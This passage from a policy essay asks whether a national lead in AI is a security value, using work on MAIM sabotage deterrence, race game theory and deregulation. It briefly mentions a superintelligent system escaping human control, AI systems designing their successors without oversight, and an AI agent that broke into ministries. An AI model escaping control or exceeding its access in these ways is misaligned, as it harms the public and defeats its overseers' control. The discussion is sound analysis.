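The president's own language is stronger. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes a 2025 executive order that promises to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order led to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the White House titled *Winning the Race*. The plan also has defensive parts, such as a centre where operators of vital infrastructure can share information about AI threats. In September 2026, President Trump said the United States would not put "brakes" on AI, according to the Associated Press and CBS News.

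None of this commits the government to the end point that Wolfers described. In the 2025 strategy, the White House rejects global domination for the United States and says the country must prevent others from achieving it. The 2026 strategy is more cautious about AI than its title suggests. It calls for "clear technological superiority" in submarines and space, but only a "competitive advantage" in military AI. It also warns against competition that uses up resources without improving security. The strategy accepts that mutual restraint sometimes serves American interests, as with the bans on biological and chemical weapons, but does not propose such restraint for AI. It says that preparing for technologies such as artificial general intelligence cannot mean halting progress, and that the United States should lead so that no breakthrough takes the country by surprise.

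China's leaders talk in similar terms. Abiri quotes President Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. A lead differs from older core values because only one country can have it, whereas every country could in principle keep its territory and govern itself. If a lead is a core value for both the United States and China, at least one of them is insecure by definition, however peaceful the other is. Most countries have no lead in AI and no prospect of one, and few people would call Denmark, for example, insecure for that reason alone.

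### The argument for counting a lead as core

The argument has three premises: advanced AI may give one country decisive power, a rival with this power would use it, and a country that fell behind could not catch up.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a detailed version of the first premise. Its subject is superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If AI systems can do skilled work, a country with more AI chips has in effect a larger workforce. In war, AI might give a country one of two advantages. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue opponents without cancelling their nuclear deterrent, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would cancel the deterrent as well. A country might achieve this by finding every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher,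 or by building defences that stop any missile fired in return.

They also explain why the change might be sudden. Suppose an AI system does research 100 times as fast as a person, and a laboratory runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this speeds up overall progress only tenfold, the laboratory gets through a decade of AI development in a year. They use the term "intelligence recursion" for this process, in which AI systems design their successors without human help.

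Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that this premise requires not just powerful AI but a very fast gain in capabilities that defeats nuclear deterrence. If capabilities grow gradually, rivals can see what is coming and build their own systems. If AI spreads through economies as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, a country may gain more from using it widely than from inventing it first. Nobody yet knows which pattern AI will follow.

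For the second premise, Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country facing a rival's superintelligence to the Aztecs facing the Conquistadors. With no authority above them, states cannot count on a stronger rival's restraint, though it does happen. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not use them on the Soviet Union, although even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes. Still, few governments would want to rely on the same restraint from a rival.

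The third premise is the most disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues think the first country to go through an intelligence recursion might stay ahead for years or indefinitely. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that leads in AI have been short. On a website where users compare chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On a standard test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times China's AI computing capacity and $109 billion in private investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

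Abiri attributes the narrowing gap between the two countries' models to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who change employers. His figures are good evidence against the idea that any lead lasts, but they come from ordinary models and end in early 2025, so they cannot show what would happen if one country's AI systems began to improve themselves much faster than the other's. Gaps also look smaller than they are on tests where both countries' models score close to the maximum.

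If all three premises hold, a country that loses its lead could lose its independence. The lead would then deserve almost as much protection as independence itself, but only because it protects that independence, and only while the premises hold.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the stakes are this high, but they argue against the United States trying to win a monopoly on superintelligence. They say a huge government project to build it would be visible from space, and China would have strong reasons to stop the project. China would be at America's mercy if the project succeeded, and might not survive if the Americans lost control of the system.

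"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that states will respond to threatening AI projects by sabotaging them, and calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A rival would start with spying, then perhaps bribe an insider to corrupt the training data or hack the system so that it performs worse than expected. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb it. Burying the data centre would take several extra years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Each country would therefore expect its bid for a monopoly to fail and have less reason to make one.

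To keep this standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. The inspectors might be AI systems that report only whether a project follows the rules, without revealing its secrets.

*Superintelligence Strategy* models MAIM on nuclear deterrence, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, which is usually obvious. A government that relies on sabotage has to act before a rival's project has harmed anyone, and has to judge from incomplete intelligence whether the project has become too dangerous. If AI improves in many small steps, there may be no clear moment to act, and the government might wait too long or attack a data centre that was only running chatbots.

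If MAIM works, it protects a value other than a lead in AI. Under MAIM, a country is secure as long as nobody gains a monopoly, so the United States and China can both be secure at the same time. This fits the White House's stated wish to prevent domination by others without seeking it for America, but it fits less well with a promise of AI dominance. If AI can give decisive military power, a country that dominates AI may come to dominate its rivals whether or not it intends to.

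### When a race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence would be extremely dangerous if its advocates' own assumptions were true. Those assumptions, which they accept for the sake of argument, are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive.

One danger is war, because a rival that expects to lose everything has reason to attack first. Rivals that did not understand the stakes would have no such reason, but they would not be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race either. Secrecy might also prevent an attack, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Rivals might also hold back because they thought they could still win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

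Another danger is loss of control. A system that can overwhelm every army in the world is the worst system to lose control of, and the rapid progress that would make it decisive leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the risks accepted in an AI race with those accepted before the first atomic test. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three in a million chance that the test would ignite the atmosphere, whereas officials in an AI race might accept a chance of disaster above 10 per cent.

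The third danger is that whoever controls such a system would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory could end American democracy. Wolfers similarly warned that if a state dominated the world, its insecurities would become internal.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate the trust dilemma with these payoffs for one state:

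| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average. Racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, so the state needs to be only about 11 per cent confident that its rival will hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

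The result depends heavily on the numbers. If holding back alone were a disaster worth −40 instead of 0, the state would need to be about 84 per cent confident. Katzke and Futerman also admit that fear of a rival can outweigh fear of an accident. In their example, an American government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't, so it goes ahead.

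Treating the lead as a core value changes the payoffs in another way. A state that only wants to keep its independence gains little by racing against a rival that holds back, so that outcome is worth only 2 to it. A state that values being ahead for its own sake might value the same outcome at 12. Racing would then be better whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. So a government that starts to value the lead as an end rather than a means may remove its own reason to cooperate, even if the technology and the rival have not changed.

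Hendrycks and colleagues raise the main objection to hopes of cooperation. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a pause would forbid, and that without reliable inspections each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Katzke and Futerman answer that satellites can detect the data centres that superintelligence would require. They concede that detection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips. Their case is therefore strongest while frontier AI needs enormous data centres, and it could weaken quickly.

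An advocate of American leadership could also say that a lead need not be decisive to be useful. Katzke and Futerman agree, and distinguish a general technological advantage from a race to superintelligence. A country could try to stay ahead in chips, medicine and cyber defence without trying to build a system that would frighten its rivals into war. But a modest lead is an ordinary national interest, and a country could lose it and remain independent. A lead therefore has the strongest claim to be a core value when it is decisive, which is also when pursuing it is most dangerous.

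### What the language of a race does to regulation

Abiri objects to the effect of this language on domestic law. He argues that when officials equate a lead in AI with national security, they turn a choice with several reasonable answers into a question of national survival, and make leniency towards companies the patriotic option. OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that state laws on AI could undermine national security. That year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on such laws, but the ban was not enacted. China made a smaller move in the same direction in 2023, when its regulators dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance but kept strict rules on content.

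Abiri gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the view that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He rejects the three assumptions it depends on: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows developers down substantially, and that arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Against the second assumption, he argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards for cars helped create Tesla and BYD.

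The best reply to Abiri uses his own evidence. If the American lead is only three months, a rule that delays every new model by three months would erase it, whereas a five-year lead could easily outlast the delay. Abiri also accepts that giving up some oversight might be rational if a year's superiority allowed a country to secure its critical infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defence.

That reply defends speed only where someone has shown what the time is for. It doesn't support the general claim about "every month". That claim gives the lead strict priority over safety, so it has the same flaw that Baldwin found in giving any core value strict priority. The reply also assumes that rules cause delay, but a duty to report incidents, for example, may not delay the next model.

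### Keeping a lead and gaining one

The United States already leads in AI on many measures, so keeping that lead looks like security in Wolfers's sense, the protection of an acquired value. A lead is also a kind of rank, which nations have long tried to keep.

To keep a lead in AI, a country must continually acquire capabilities that nobody has yet, whereas it can keep a province by holding on to what it has. If it stopped developing new models, it would soon fall behind, even if it guarded its existing ones perfectly. A rival that is behind and wants to overtake is clearly seeking something new, even if its leaders also call this security.

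According to Wolfers, a state may be content with its territory but still feel unsafe, and so acquire something new to protect what it has, as France did when it occupied Germany's industrial Ruhr region in 1923. A country could similarly seek new AI capabilities only to defend its existing independence. Its pursuit of a lead would then be a security policy, but other countries may not find that reassuring. Wolfers concluded that states that want to preserve the existing order are not necessarily peaceful. He also noted that rivals cannot reliably tell power meant for resistance from power meant for attack, so one country's precautions provoke another's, which can cancel the first country's gain in security.

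The answer also moves the argument back to independence. If France's occupation was a security policy, that was because it was supposed to bring safety, and one could ask whether it did.

### A test for derived values

Anyone who calls a lead in AI a security matter should name the older value it protects and estimate how much protection one more month of lead would add. This applies Baldwin's marginal approach to time instead of money.

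An invented version of the blackout case shows how this might work. A country has 100 substations with software flaws that a new AI model can find. Attackers will have an equally good model once the country's lead runs out, and there is a 30 per cent chance that they will then shut down every unrepaired substation. Engineers can repair 20 substations a month.

| Length of lead | Substations still exposed when it ends | Expected losses that the last month prevents |
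|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40 | 6 |
| 4 months | 20 | 6 |
| 5 months | 0 | 6 |
| 6 months | 0 | 0 |

The country can gain each extra month of lead by skipping some safety tests on its next model. Each month gained this way adds 5 percentage points to the chance of an accident that shuts down all 100 substations, an expected loss of 5 substations. The fourth and fifth months are narrowly worth this risk, but the sixth is not. If the chance of an attack were 20 per cent, each useful month would prevent an expected loss of only 4 substations, so none would be worth the risk.

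The lead protects the grid only because engineers use the time to repair it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that operators of critical infrastructure sometimes leave flaws unrepaired for years or even decades, often because they cannot interrupt the service. For such an operator, a few more months of lead may add almost no protection, and hiring more engineers would help more.

The estimate is much harder when the older value is independence. If superintelligence arrives in a sudden jump, a single month might decide whether a country stays independent, while a month gained two years earlier might make no difference. Officials would not know in advance whether a given month was decisive. They could still be asked what they expect the lead to do, such as make a first strike on the country's submarines less likely to succeed, and whether quieter submarines would do that more safely.

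A lead does little for the values at stake in the other three cases. The company whose agent broke into the ministries may well be domestic, and a race would leave it less time to test the agent. Having a better model than China's does not by itself help borrowers whom a bank treats unfairly. A race could worsen the loss of influence by adding to the competitive pressure to replace people with AI. A government that defended its lead as a way to protect self-government would have to show that the lead does more to keep foreign rulers out than the race does to take decisions away from its own citizens.
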